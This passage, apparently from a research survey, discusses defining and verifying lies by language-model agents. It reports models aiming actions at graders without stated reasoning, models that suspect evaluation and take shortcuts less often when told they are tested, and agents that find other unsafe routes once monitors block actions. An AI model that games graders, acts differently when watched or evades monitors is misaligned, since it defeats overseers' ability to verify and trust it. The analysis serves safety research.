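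Role-play raises a separate doubt about whether a model intends to deceive, which the clause I_r B_w p in the definition of a lie requires. The usual assistant persona rarely deceives, so researchers often put a model into a fictional scenario that encourages deception. The model may then be following an instruction to play a deceptive character, with no intention of misleading anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, which makes it harder to tell whether the clause B_r ¬p holds. If the model calls a statement true in one conversation and false in another, it may have lied in one of them or been sincere in both.

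Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems and find none sufficient alone. Researchers who look only for statements that the model believes to be false don't have to show intention, but they still have to show belief. If they train a model to deceive, they know how it behaves but not why. The same uncertainty about motive limits what Højmark and colleagues' checks can establish, because a model trained to please the grader might do so by reflex.

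Another option is to label cases by the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Smith and colleagues considered this sound for 2025 models but not necessarily for later ones. It already misses some cases. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted evaluations, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without explicit reasoning about the grader.

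### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural methods also assume that a system behaves in use as it does when researchers observe it. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this and still behave as usual, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests.

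Anthropic looked for this influence inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a specific choice. This resembles the requirement that a representation should guide behaviour as well as be present. Of the transcripts, 43% scored at least 6, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how, or how much, awareness changes the model's behaviour.

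*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect in a single environment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without the sentence and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative.

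Such an effect could invalidate a verification result. Suppose the robot falsely reports a blocked aisle as clear 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 20% of the time otherwise. If it thinks so in 96% of test cases, the observed error rate is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 1.8%. A model built from these data satisfies the requirement that at least 95% of reports about blocked aisles are correct. If the robot thinks it is being tested only 10% of the time in the warehouse, the error rate there is 18.1%, and the requirement fails.

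A designer could add a variable to the model for whether the robot suspects a test. However, only about four in 100 test cases would show how the robot behaves when it does not suspect a test, and those four might be unusual in other ways. The designer would also need to know how often the robot suspects a test during ordinary work.

### What is verified about language-model agents

Most formal work on language-model agents concerns what they do. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of agents that carry out plans with several steps, such as a series of calls to other software. They treat a plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a formula of LTL, CTL or PCTL about those actions and the states in which they occur. For example, the rule that an agent must authenticate itself before it reads any data is:

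¬reads data W authenticated

The rule uses the weak "until", so an agent that never authenticates itself satisfies it as long as it never reads data. The definition includes no operators for belief or intention.

Since a language model may produce a different plan each time, the most mature method is runtime monitoring, in which a program checks each proposed action against the rules and blocks any action that breaks one. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. The guarantees from monitoring cover only single actions or a few steps ahead, and Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task.

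Writing the rules can also introduce errors. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of requirements in only 25% to 34% of cases when translating them from ordinary language into a formal planning language. If a rule is mistranslated, a monitor that enforces it correctly can still permit what the designer wanted to prevent.

Blocking unsafe actions does not necessarily make the results safe either. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This persistence resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment. A designer who knew what such an agent was trying to achieve could anticipate its next route instead of blocking one action at a time.

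Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They expect further research to change the figures substantially.

### Whose beliefs does an epistemic layer represent?

A few designs from 2026 add an explicit record of knowledge or belief. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture in which a language model suggests actions, and a component called the Guard allows or blocks them after checking a symbolic record of what each agent knows.

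They work this out for agents that each start with one secret and exchange everything they know in calls between two agents. Suppose agent *a* may call agent *b* only if *a* does not know *b*'s secret. The Guard permits the first call from *a* to *b*, and the record then lists both agents as knowing both secrets. If the language model suggests the same call again, the Guard blocks it.

The design also gives the agents degrees of uncertainty and defines knowledge as probability 1. Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing these probabilities never changes the Guard's decisions, as long as every possibility keeps a probability above zero. They also show that an algorithm can check the Guard's conditions in this setting if no knowledge operator appears inside another. They report no implementation.

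This record describes the knowledge of the agents in the symbolic model. "Agent *a* knows *b*'s secret" is true if the recorded calls have passed the secret to *a*. The network acting as *a* may no longer have the secret in its context window, or may not use it. Conversely, it may have obtained the secret from a document outside the record.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a method of keeping a similar record of a conversation. A language model, the Interpreter, classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting or revising a claim. A conventional program then updates a map of which claims depend on which others and whether each one still stands. A proposed reply passes the check if every claim it depends on still stands. For example, when engineers debugging a system withdraw an observation, the map shows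 every conclusion that relied on it.

They chose to check the conversation because checking the network is so difficult. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and deciding whether even a simplified kind of transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer's description. The time needed to check a reply against the map grows only in proportion to the map's size.

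The record also improved the models' answers. On questions about facts that later text had replaced, the accuracy of five language models ranged from 0.46 to 0.95 without the record and from 0.94 to 0.98 with it. These questions were simple, and the program received the updates in a structured form. When the Interpreter had to extract the updates from ordinary text, the method still did better than retrieving passages from the conversation. The formal guarantees apply to the map, so if the Interpreter misunderstands an utterance, the map can be wrong without violating any of them.

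The map records what the participants have publicly claimed and not withdrawn. A language model might generate a reply for reasons unrelated to those claims, and the reply would still pass if the claims happened to support it. In a BDI program, the belief list helps determine what the program does. The map can inform the language model and be used to reject its proposals, but it does not determine what the model proposes.

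Such a veto could still be useful in the warehouse. Suppose the robot may say "clear" only if a record of its sensor readings supports the statement. As long as the record is accurate, this rule stops the robot from calling a blocked aisle clear, whether the network is lying, giving a stock reply or misreading its sensors. Nobody has to decide what the network believes. The rule would fail if a faulty camera corrupted the record, and it would not prevent statements that are true but misleading, or misleading silences.
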